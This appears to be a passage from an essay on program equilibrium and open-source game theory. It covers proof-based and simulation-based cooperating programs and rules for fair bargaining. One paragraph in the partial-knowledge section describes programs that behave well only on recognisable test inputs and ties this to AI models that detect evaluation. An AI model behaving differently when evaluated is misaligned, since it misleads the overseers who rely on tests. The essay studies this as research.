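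Suppose two people each write a FairBot. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if A has a proof, so □A implies B. In the same way, □B implies A.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" also has a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, both A and B are true.
4. We can carry out steps 1 to 3 inside Peano arithmetic, since they use only the two programs' code and elementary logic. Löb's theorem then gives us a proof of "A and B".
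5. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses self-reference, as a quine does. Let p be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic, lets us construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then p".

1. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so we can also prove that L has one.
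2. L tells us that p follows if L has a proof. Combining this with step 1, we get a proof of p.
3. A proof of p would make p true, because of the FairBots' code.
4. We have now shown that if L has a proof, then p is true. That is what L claims, so we have proved L.
5. Since L has a proof, p follows.

The argument doesn't depend on the FairBots' exact source code. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two programs can be in different programming languages and can even search for proofs from different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms are strong enough for the argument. FairBot is also a best response to itself, because it earns 3 against a copy, and an opponent could earn more only by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

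### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with "output Cooperate", because it can easily prove that this program cooperates. Both earn 3, though FairBot could have earned 5 by defecting. "Output Cooperate" doesn't exploit FairBot, since it earns no more than a copy of FairBot would. In a population of FairBots, though, unconditional cooperators could become common by chance, as they can among tit-for-tat players, and defectors could then exploit the unconditional cooperators.

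Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this waste. It cooperates only if both of these exist:

- a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof, from slightly stronger axioms, that the opponent defects against "output Defect".

"Output Cooperate" fails the second test because it cooperates with everybody, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5. FairBot and a copy of PrudentBot pass both tests.

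The stronger axioms are those of Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it contains no contradiction. PrudentBot needs this assumption to prove that FairBot defects against "output Defect". FairBot defects only when there is no proof that "output Defect" cooperates, and a contradiction would make it possible to prove anything, including that. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so Peano arithmetic alone is not enough. If PrudentBot ran both tests with the weaker axioms, it would defect against its own copy.

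With the stronger axioms, PrudentBot and its copy cooperate:

1. We can prove that "output Defect" defects. If arithmetic is consistent, there is then no proof that it cooperates.
2. PrudentBot therefore defects against "output Defect". This is a proof from the stronger axioms, so a copy of PrudentBot passes the second test.
3. Only the first test remains. It has the same form as FairBot's rule, so Löb's theorem applies again.

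PrudentBot never cooperates with a defector either, which makes it a best response to itself.

Barasz and colleagues consider programs whose actions depend only on what one can prove about their opponents' actions. They show that such a program cannot both cooperate mutually with FairBot and defect against "output Cooperate" unless it considers how the opponent acts against some third program.

However, PrudentBot is easy to fool. A program that defects against the exact text "output Defect" and cooperates with every other program passes both tests. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with it, although defecting would have earned PrudentBot 5.

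### Searching with a limited budget

FairBot, as defined so far, cannot be implemented as a program. Its search never ends if no proof exists, and no general procedure can decide whether a given statement has a proof. Critch therefore has FairBot check every proof of up to k characters and defect if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates.

With a small budget, two FairBots find no proof and both defect. Löb's theorem doesn't settle what happens with a larger budget of k characters, because a proof might exist but be longer than that. Increasing k doesn't obviously help, because the statement to prove is about programs with budget k, so it changes when k does.

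Critch proved a version of the theorem for this case. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with budget k cooperate". Suppose we can prove that, for every k, a proof of p(k) with at most k characters would make p(k) true. Then there is some threshold above which p(k) holds for every k, and a single proof covers all these values at once. (Critch's theorem also allows other limits on proof length, provided they grow fast enough with k.)

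We can turn this general proof into one about a particular budget k just by writing in the number. In binary, a budget of a million takes 20 digits and a budget of 10¹⁰⁰ takes 333. The proof's length grows far more slowly than the budget, so for large k the proof fits within the budget and both FairBots find it.

Critch also shows that two programs cooperate once their budgets are large enough, provided each cooperates whenever it can find a proof of the other's cooperation within its budget, which must allow extra characters for longer opponents. The programs need not be FairBots or have equal budgets.

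Going through every text of k characters is impractical, because even an alphabet of 30 symbols gives more than 10¹⁴⁷ texts of 100 characters. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, therefore establish what such programs do by proving theorems about them rather than by running them. They also replace an assumption in a later version of Critch's result, that the length of a formal check of a proof grows at most in proportion to the length of the proof. They specify a concrete proof system, prove a weaker limit on the length of such checks, and show that this is enough for two FairBots to cooperate. They had a computer verify the proofs.

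A budget is a bigger problem for PrudentBot. To recognise a copy of itself, it must prove, in at most k characters, that a search of k characters would fail. Whether it can do so depends on an open question about how many characters it takes to prove that no proof within a given length reaches a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues find that a PrudentBot with the same budget for both tests cooperates with its copy if such proofs are short enough, and otherwise defects.

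In the second case, PrudentBot would earn 1 against its copy and would no longer be a best response to itself. The program that defects only against the exact text "output Defect" would exploit PrudentBot. This program's behaviour is easy to prove by comparing texts, so PrudentBot would cooperate with it, and the program would earn 3.

### Cooperating by default

FairBot defects when it finds no proof that the opponent cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues compare it with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. They call this second program CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", and they call the FairBot with a budget DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

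Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when their budgets are large, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. For both programs, Löb's theorem leads to the action that follows a successful search.

Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open what DupocBot and CupodBot do against each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever their common budget. The proof swaps the words "cooperate" and "defect":

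1. Swapping the two words everywhere in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa.
2. The proof system treats the two actions alike, so the same swap turns every proof into another proof of equal length. A search in the swapped program therefore succeeds exactly when the original search does.
3. Swapping both programs must then reverse both actions. But it also gives us the same two programs in exchanged positions. So CupodBot always does the opposite of what DupocBot does.
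4. DupocBot can't cooperate while CupodBot defects, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. The only possibility left is that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 2 depends on the proof system's symmetry, which Duclaux and colleagues built in deliberately, so the theorem may not hold for systems without it.

With the payoffs used above, DupocBot earns 5 against CupodBot, while a copy of CupodBot earns 1, so CupodBot is not a best response to itself. CupodBot does detect simple defectors, since it can easily prove that "output Defect" defects. It fails to detect DupocBot's defection because DupocBot defects only after a failed search, and CupodBot finds no proof within its budget that DupocBot will defect.

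Löb's theorem can also make a program ignore its opponent. Critch, Dennis and Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and thought it would cooperate with "output Cooperate". Duclaux and colleagues show that with a large enough budget it defects against everyone. Whenever the program defects, that statement is true because its "if" part is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore prove the statement and make the program defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

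### Recognition by simulation

Proofs are of little use when the opponent's code is hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues give the example of large neural networks. It may be impossible to prove anything about such a network's output, but a program can still run the network.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* proposes a program that does this without getting stuck in a loop:

1. With a small probability e, cooperate at once.
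2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's text and do whatever it does.

Oesterheld calls this program the ε-grounded FairBot, shortened here to *grounded FairBot*. He compares it to tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

When two grounded FairBots meet, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level, the current program cooperates immediately with probability e, which ends the chain. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after an average of (1 − e)/e simulations, or nine if e is 1/10. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies that action, so both players are certain to cooperate. The chain still ends if only one player has a positive e.

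The grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with defectors. If e is 1/10, it earns 0.9 on average against "output Defect", while FairBot earns 1 against the same program. A smaller e reduces this loss but makes the simulations longer.

### How large e can be

If e is too large, the grounded FairBot has exploiters and is no longer a best response to itself. To find the limit, suppose that an opponent cooperates with probability p. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability

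c = e + (1 − e)p.

The simulated opponent makes its random choices afresh, so what it does in the simulation and what it does in the actual game are independent. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the opponent earns on average

3pc + (1 − p)(5c + 1 − c) = 1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)p − (1 − e)p².

If p is 1, the opponent earns 3, the self-play payoff. If the opponent always defects, p is 0 and it earns 1 + 4e, which is at most 3 when e is at most 1/2.

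An opponent that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Let it defect with a very small probability d. It gains 2 each time it defects, since it gets 5 instead of 3. The grounded FairBot copies the defection with probability (1 − e)d, almost always at a moment when the opponent is cooperating, and this costs the opponent 3. The deviation doesn't pay if

2d ≤ 3(1 − e)d, or e ≤ 1/3.

| e | Payoff from always defecting | Highest payoff any opponent can get | How often that opponent cooperates |
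|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 3.00 | Always |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 3.00 | Always |
| 0.4 | 2.60 | 3.02 | 83% of the time |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 50% of the time |

At e = 1/2, an opponent gains nothing by always defecting, but one that tosses a coin to choose its move earns more than a copy of the grounded FairBot would. When the grounded FairBot defects, a cooperating opponent loses 3 and a defecting one loses 4. An opponent that always defects loses 4 every time the grounded FairBot copies it, while one that randomizes will often lose only 3.

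Oesterheld allows any e up to 2/3, using a table in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. Constant defection earns 1 + 3e, which is at most 3 if e is at most 2/3. An occasional defection gains 1 and loses 3(1 − e), which gives the same limit. In this table, the other player's defection lowers a player's payoff by 3 whether that player cooperates or defects, so an opponent gains nothing by mixing cooperation and defection.

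In the general notation for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with T > R > P > S, the two conditions are

- e ≤ (R − P)/(T − P), so that constant defection doesn't pay;
- e ≤ (2R − T − S)/(R − S), so that occasional defection doesn't pay.

An opponent's gain is the product of 1 − p and a linear expression in p, so if that expression is not positive at either extreme of p, the opponent cannot gain at any value in between. The second limit is positive only if R is more than the average of T and S. Otherwise, an opponent can gain by defecting occasionally, however small e is. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has the same requirement, which rules out gains from taking turns, and it plays a similar role here even though the players play only once.

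A small change in how a program copies its opponent's probability can destroy the equilibrium. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* notes that NicerBot, a program that cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects of its opponent, is not a best response to itself. Suppose NicerBot adds e to the opponent's probability, up to a maximum of 1. If the opponent cooperates with probability 1 − e, NicerBot always cooperates, and the opponent earns 3 + 2e on average. The grounded FairBot cooperates for certain only with an opponent that also cooperates for certain.

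### What simulation can and cannot sustain

A single simulation gives only weak evidence about a program that acts at random. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then return $4 and keep $2, which is fair, or keep all $6.

Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the simulated program is fair. If player 2's program is greedy with probability g, it gets the money with probability 1 − g and earns on average

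(1 − g)(2 + 4g).

At g = 1/4, player 2 earns $2.25, so being greedy a quarter of the time earns more than the $2 from always being fair. Cooper and colleagues have player 1 run two independent simulations and send the money only if both are fair. Player 2 then earns (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), which is never more than $2. Both simulations end because player 2's program can be "output Fair", which simulates nobody.

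Repeated sampling is more complicated when both programs simulate each other, and so is any game with three or more players. If each of three programs runs both of the others, one simulation can start two more, each of which can start another two. With e = 1/10, the probability that the whole process ends is at most 1/9.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random number of time steps. If the number is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other programs with altered random numbers that put them on earlier steps, so the simulations can't go on forever. The number of simulations can still grow very large, but most are duplicates, so storing the results keeps the average running time finite.

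How well this works depends on whether the programs share a source of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for the case where they do. For small enough e, simulation can sustain any payoffs that give each player more than their minmax value, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. If a deviator uses the shared numbers to decide when to defect, all the simulations reproduce the defection, and if it uses private numbers, the other programs can detect this and punish it.

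Without shared random numbers, some of these outcomes are out of reach. In an example that Cooper and colleagues give, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If at least two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.
- If anyone defects and fewer than two hire lawyers, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each (or the only defector does), and the others get nothing.
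- If nobody defects and exactly one pirate hires a lawyer, that pirate gets 9 and the others 10.

To deter pirate 1 from defecting, pirates 2 and 3 have to hire lawyers at the same time. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using private random numbers. The other two can detect this only in separate simulations, and each detects it with probability at most 3/4. If they hire lawyers whenever they detect it, both do so at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages at least 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Either way, pirate 1 earns more than 10 on average by deviating.

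Cooper and colleagues prove that the pirates cannot fully cooperate in equilibrium if their programs use one another's code only by running it and have no shared random numbers. The theorem does not cover programs that punish others by refusing to halt. Programs that compare texts can sustain full cooperation easily, because two copies of the same program can hire lawyers against any player whose text differs and limit that player's payoff to 9.

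The difficulty disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. Oesterheld's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, since a player gains 1 by defecting and 3 if the other cooperates. Cooper and colleagues prove that in these games, simulation without shared random numbers can sustain any payoffs that independent strategies can produce, as long as each player gets more than their minmax value.

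### Which designs cooperate with one another

FairBot and the grounded FairBot can cooperate with programs built on other principles, so they avoid a more general form of CliqueBot's problem. Oesterheld considers four designs: FairBot, PrudentBot, the grounded FairBot, and CIMCIC, a program by Critch, Dennis and Russell that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". He shows that, with one small change to PrudentBot, any two of them cooperate and form a program equilibrium.

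FairBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates. The grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot, so it cooperates too. A proof of its cooperation would thus make it cooperate, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The argument for CIMCIC is shorter. CIMCIC needs to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent does too, and this is true of a program that copies it.

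PrudentBot tests whether its opponent defects against the program "output Defect". The grounded FairBot does this only with probability 1 − e, so it would fail a test that required certainty. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test to require defection with a probability of at least θ, where θ is at most 1 − e. If e is 1/10, θ can be at most 90 per cent.

The next table gives each program's average payoff against four opponents. The FairBot and PrudentBot here have no limit on their search, and the grounded FairBot has e = 1/10.

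| Program | An exact copy | A copy with an added comment | Output Cooperate | Output Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grounded FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

All four are best responses to themselves. PrudentBot does at least as well as the others against each of these opponents, but it is the one whose cooperation with its own copy becomes uncertain when its search is limited.

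### Partial knowledge of the opponent

Players may not be able to read each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about the opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted, and it depends on which one the opponent actually submitted.

Some of this information can be useless for sustaining cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program the player might submit and any action, some other program takes that action and looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses a program at random, the program game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection, because a player who expects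 cooperation can switch to an identical-looking program that defects, and the opponent cannot respond.

If a player learns about a program only by testing it on a fixed set of inputs, an exploiter can behave well on those inputs and defect on all others. Tests can deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from a real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the concern that AI models may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

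DupocBot needs a new rule when it has only a belief about which program it faces. In Duclaux and colleagues' version, it takes each program that the opponent might be and looks for a proof that this program would cooperate if it knew for certain that it was facing DupocBot. DupocBot then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, which Duclaux and colleagues call the program's *caution*. Unlike the original, this version can be exploited, because the actual opponent may be a defector that resembles the cooperators.

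Duclaux and colleagues studied how much information cooperation requires by computing the equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma between eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and the two constant programs. They varied α and the transparency t, which is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. At t = 0 a program learns nothing about its opponent, and at t = 1 it learns which program it faces. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common.

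Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency (t) rose. With α = 0.8 and beliefs based on how similarly programs behave, at t = 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection. At t = 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached one. With α = 0.5, the change came at t = 0.14, or at t = 0.07 when beliefs were based on how similar the programs' code was. With α = 1, the programs cooperated fully only when they could identify their opponents exactly.

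These figures depend on the payoffs and the eight programs. They also depend on the open question about proof lengths that affects PrudentBot, because the answer determines what DupocBot does against two of the other programs. For these results, Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the proofs don't fit into the budget. When they assumed the opposite, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

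## Which outcome the algorithm should enforce

Before a program can punish exploiters, it needs an outcome to enforce. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obvious choice is mutual cooperation. In the demand game, a program can use punishment to enforce any of the 121 pairs of requests. A program that asks for 8 dollars as player 1 and 2 dollars as player 2, and punishes any opponent that asks for more, is a best response to itself, and so is one that always asks for 5.

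Slepnev insisted that "fairness and enforcement are orthogonal issues" in the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. Fallenstein hoped to extend a proof-searching algorithm to games with more than two actions. Slepnev replied that this was easy if one took any accepted rule for a fair outcome, used Löb's theorem to coordinate on it, and otherwise played the minmax strategy. But he said this would only enforce an old idea with Löb's theorem instead of by comparing source code.

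An algorithm therefore needs a *selection rule*, which picks an outcome for each game, as well as a way to enforce it.

Identical programs in identical positions have an obvious outcome to aim for, so the need for a selection rule can be easy to overlook. If the players' payoffs differ even slightly, they no longer have an obvious outcome to aim for.

### Two kinds of game with an accepted answer

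Slepnev considered the problem solved for symmetric games and for games in which players can transfer payoffs to each other.

In a symmetric game, the players can aim for the highest equal payoff, using a shared random signal if it helps. In Chicken, the highest equal payoff from randomising independently is about 2.01, while tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver an average of 3. Neither driver gains by ignoring the result of the toss. The driver who is supposed to swerve would crash by going straight, and the driver who is supposed to go straight would get 2 instead of 5 by swerving. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*.

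For games in which players can pay each other, Slepnev used the *Shapley value*. If the players join a group one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the average amount they add to what the group can secure, taken over all possible orders of joining. Suppose one firm can secure 20 alone, another can secure 10, and together they can earn 50. If the first firm joins first, it adds 20 and the second adds 30. If the second joins first, it adds 10 and the first adds 40. Their Shapley values are therefore 30 for the first firm and 20 for the second.

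For two players this amounts to splitting the gains from cooperation equally. Player 1 gets

v₁ + (W − v₁ − v₂)/2,

where W is the largest total payoff and v₁ and v₂ are the players' minmax values.

In *Freaky Fairness*, programs that recognise each other earn W and then make payments until everyone has their Shapley value. Slepnev was disturbed to find that the division can depend on outcomes that nobody would choose. In his example, the best outcome gives the players 6 in total and each player can secure 2.5, so each gets 3. Another outcome gives player 1 about 3 and player 2 about 2. If player 1's payoff there rises from 3 to 3.10, player 1 can secure about 2.54 and so gets about 3.02, although the programs never play that outcome.

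The mistake Slepnev later acknowledged appears only with three or more players. *Freaky unfairness*, by the LessWrong user benelliott, describes a game in which three players each nominate someone, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. Each player's Shapley value is $100. A player who deviates alone gets nothing, because the other two can nominate one of themselves and share the prize. But two players who deviate together can do the same and take $150 each, and the remaining player can't stop them.

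No other division fixes this, because every pair would have to receive the full $300. Each player belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to $600, not the $900 required. The programs still form an ordinary Nash equilibrium, since no player can gain by switching alone, but Slepnev's stronger claim that no group could gain by switching together fails.

### Asymmetric games without payments

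Without payments, the players have no common unit for comparing gains. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten changes which outcomes count as giving the players equal gains, even though that player would still make the same choices.

Some rules avoid this problem but lead to different outcomes. Suppose two players can divide 10 dollars in any way, but both get nothing if they fail to agree. Player 2 needs 4 dollars to pay a debt and has no use for more.

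- The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Here it gives player 1 $6 and player 2 $4.
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives both players the same fraction of the most they could hope for, which is $10 for player 1 and $4 for player 2. It gives them about $7.14 and $2.86.

Rescaling either player's payoffs changes neither result, and both rules follow from plausible axioms. Slepnev had the impression that the literature on more general games offered many solutions, each with its own axioms, and no agreement on which to use.

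He also suspected that some payoff tables leave out information that would settle the matter in practice. The demand game's table, for example, doesn't show how patient the players are. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of bargaining, players take turns making offers, and the result depends on how much each loses by waiting. If each round of delay reduces the value by 5 per cent for player 1 and 10 per cent for player 2, and player 1 makes the first offer, player 1 gets about $6.90 out of $10.

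### Nash's threat game

The Nash bargaining solution requires a *disagreement point*, the payoffs that the players get if they fail to agree. In the debt example it was part of the story, but in a game like Chicken it depends on what the drivers would do without a deal. Another commenter pointed Slepnev to a 1953 paper in which Nash derives the disagreement point from the game itself:

1. Each player commits to a threat, a strategy (possibly mixed) to play if they reach no agreement.
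2. The two threats together produce payoffs d₁ and d₂, which become the disagreement point.
3. The players then agree on the outcome that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Players choose their threats knowing how step 3 works. Under any agreement it produces, one player could gain only at the other's expense, so their interests in choosing threats are directly opposed. Nash showed that this contest has a definite value, which gives each player a unique payoff.

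Suppose driver 2 in Chicken has a more fragile car and loses 102 in a crash, while driver 1 still loses 100. A lottery over who swerves can produce any pair of payoffs between (5, 1) and (1, 5) that sums to 6. Each driver does best by threatening to go straight, so the disagreement point is (−100, −102). The product (u₁ + 100)(u₂ + 102) is largest when its two factors are equal, which gives driver 1 a payoff of 4 and driver 2 a payoff of 2. Driver 1 therefore goes straight in three encounters out of four. If driver 2 loses 104 or more in a crash, driver 2 always swerves and gets 1.

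Slepnev conceded that Nash's paper seemed to give a unique fair solution for every two-player game, which he had thought very unlikely to exist, but he had failed to turn it into a form of utility maximisation. A commenter suggested treating the pair as a new agent whose utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two players' gains, since maximising this sum also maximises the product of the gains. But this makes the pair the maximiser. A program that maximises only its own payoff doesn't arrive at this rule, so a programmer has to build it in.

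Nash's rule also rewards players for being able to hurt each other. If players can make payments, player 1 ends up with (W + d₁ − d₂)/2, so each dollar of harm that player 1 can credibly threaten at no personal cost gains them 50 cents. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a LessWrong post by Diffractor, gives an example in which you can demand $500 because you have an option that you don't care about but someone else would pay $1,000 to avoid.

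Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options never leaves a player worse off. In Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel can't swerve, so any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car gets a steering wheel, the opponent will start demanding that the driver swerve some of the time.

Diffractor's first alternative is to use a correlated equilibrium as the disagreement point, so that neither player's fallback involves doing harm they would rather not do. In Chicken, this rules out the crash but still allows (5, 1), (1, 5) and any lottery between them, so the drivers would have to bargain over the fallback instead. A commenter objected that an updateless agent might well choose a policy of going straight if bargaining fails, in which case the crash is not an absurd fallback.

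### Values that resist threats

In 2022 Diffractor proposed the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. A coin toss gives one player the initiative.
2. That player picks a strategy and assumes that the other will reply in whatever way is best for the other.
3. The player with the initiative then offers the other just enough money to switch to the reply with the highest total payoff, and keeps the rest.
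4. If another pair of strategies has a higher total still, the players move to it, and the player without the initiative keeps the extra.

Each player's ROSE value is the average over the two results of the coin toss. In Chicken, the driver with the initiative goes straight and the other swerves, so the payoffs are 5 and 1, and each driver averages 3. Making driver 2's car more fragile doesn't change these averages, because driver 2 was going to swerve anyway.

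Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is unaffected by a player's options to destroy another player's payoff if using them doesn't lower the player's own payoff and they can accompany any action, but acknowledged that other kinds of threat can still work. In games without payments, the method can also produce several answers, and the players must then bargain over which to use.

In larger games, groups can threaten to leave. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive from axioms a solution in which such threats act only as constraints. Suppose three people share $120, and two of them could get $60 without the third. An equal division gives those two $80 together, more than they could get by leaving, so under this solution their threat has no effect and everyone gets $40. The Shapley value would give the third person only $20 and the others $50 each.

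### When two punishers disagree

If programmers use different selection rules, their programs will clash. Suppose program A's fair split is 6 dollars for player 1 and 4 for player 2, while program B's is an equal division. Each program demands its fair share and accepts no less. Each is a best response to itself. But if A is player 1 and B is player 2, they demand 6 and 5, and both get nothing. If they swap positions, they demand 4 and 5 and waste a dollar.

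Giving in some of the time helps a great deal. When A is player 1, B can lower its request from 5 to 4 with probability 5/6 without letting A average more than 5. A can lower its own request from 6 to 5 with probability 4/5 without letting B average more than 4. If they randomise independently, the possible results are:

| A asks for | B asks for | Probability | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
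| 6 | 5 | 1/30 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 5/30 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4/30 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 20/30 | 5 | 4 |

A averages 5 and B averages 4, so each gets what the other considers fair. Together they lose one dollar on average instead of all ten.

### Yudkowsky's rule and Armstrong's alternative

For such disagreements, Yudkowsky designed the rule described earlier, under which a program accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side loses by it too. In his four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* considers a player 1 who thinks that 12 points each is fair and a player 2 who thinks that player 1 should get 11 and player 2 should get 13. (The game can't quite produce this result: if player 1 gets 11, player 2 can get at most 12⅔. The argument doesn't depend on it.)

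If player 1 accepted 11 points for itself and 13 for player 2, other players would have a reason to adopt player 2's view of fairness. If both refused to compromise, they would defect in every round and get 8 each. Yudkowsky suggests that they settle on 10 for player 1 and 11 for player 2. Each then gets one point less than the other considers fair for them, so neither gains by insisting on their own view.

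To find such a compromise, each player writes a list that starts with the outcome they consider fair. Each later entry is worse for both players and more unfair to the player who wrote the list, for example (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The lists should meet at some outcome unless one player's standard of fairness is extreme, in which case both players defect.

One objection to Yudkowsky's compromise is that it wastes value, because the players get 21 points in total when they could have had 24. Stuart Armstrong replied with a simpler rule, under which each player gets what the *other* player considers fair for them. Player 1 then gets 11 and player 2 gets 12, so both do better than under the compromise. Armstrong argued that this is the best they can do if neither may get more than the other thinks they deserve.

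Under Armstrong's rule, a player's standard of fairness affects only the other player's payoff, so a player neither gains nor loses by exaggerating it. This is the weakness of exact ties described earlier. Armstrong wondered whether players could blackmail each other by threatening to change their standards.

Yudkowsky worried about how Armstrong's rule would work in a population. Suppose nearly everyone thinks 5 dollars each is fair in the demand game, but a few players will settle for 4. Under Armstrong's rule, a player who starts claiming 6 still gets 5 from the majority and gets 6 from the few, so everyone has a reason to claim 6. But when two players who claim 6 meet, each gets only 4. Yudkowsky therefore wanted players to lose more by exaggerating than they gain from those who settle for less.

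Armstrong's rule is a special case of Yudkowsky's in which this cost is zero. Let x be player 1's payoff and y player 2's. Suppose that for every point by which players fall short of what they consider their own fair share, they lower the most they will let the other have by c points. The players then settle where

y = 12 − c(12 − x) and x = 11 − c(13 − y).

| c | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
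| 0 | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 10.89 | 11.89 | 22.78 |
| 0.25 | 10.67 | 11.67 | 22.33 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 21 |

Armstrong's outcome is in the first row and Yudkowsky's in the last. Even with a small penalty, a player loses points by exaggerating. At c = 0.1, player 2 loses about 0.11 points by claiming 14 instead of 13 and allowing player 1 only 10. The two players together lose only 0.22 points compared with Armstrong's rule.

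Both rules assume that each player already has a standard of fairness. Yudkowsky called his standard a "magical" solution and left open where it comes from.

### Fair sets

Scott Garrabrant made the idea precise in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). Each player has a *fair set*, which contains every outcome that the player doesn't classify as exploitation of itself. The players choose an outcome that is in everyone's fair set and is *Pareto optimal* within that overlap, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap is better for one player without being worse for another.

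The fair sets might have no outcome in common, so Garrabrant requires that each player have at least one response they consider fair, whatever the others do. These responses must also form a convex set (any mixture of two fair responses is also fair) and must not change abruptly as the others change their strategies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash used to prove that equilibria exist, then shows that at least one outcome is in every fair set. The set of these shared outcomes is also closed and bounded, so it contains a Pareto-optimal outcome.

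Garrabrant illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. As the sequel in the *Cooperative Oracles* series gives them, the payoffs are

U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q.

If each player objects only to getting less than the other, player 1's fair set is p ≤ q and player 2's is q ≤ p. The two sets overlap where p = q, and the best outcome there is full cooperation, which gives each player 1. Against a program that keeps to p ≤ q, an opponent gets 2p − q, which is at most q and so at most 1. The program gets 1 against itself, so it is a best response to itself.

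In another example, each player thinks it fair to cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates. Each therefore expects a payoff of 1.1 and is willing to let the other have 0.8. Each lowers the other's allowance by 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1 (c = 0.1 in the table above). Both end up cooperating about 77 per cent of the time and get about 0.77, whereas Armstrong's rule would give each 0.8.

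The method doesn't always pick a single outcome. Suppose player 2 always cooperates and considers that fair, while player 1 objects only to getting less than player 2. Then player 1 can cooperate with any probability, and every resulting outcome, from (1, 1) to (2, −1), is Pareto optimal. Garrabrant's procedure chooses among them arbitrarily.

The procedure also has trouble with bystanders. The sequel adds a third player who has no choices to make and whose payoff is −U₁ − U₂. Any change that helps the first two players now hurts the third, so every outcome is Pareto optimal. With the fair sets p ≤ q and q ≤ p, the procedure could then choose mutual defection. The sequel modifies the notion of optimality to handle such players.

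### Making disagreement cheaper

Players who disagree about what is fair may still agree to make their conflicts less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how players bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *CLR’s Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) takes the concept from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. The usual method is to reduce the harm from conflict while committing to bargain as if the harm were unchanged.

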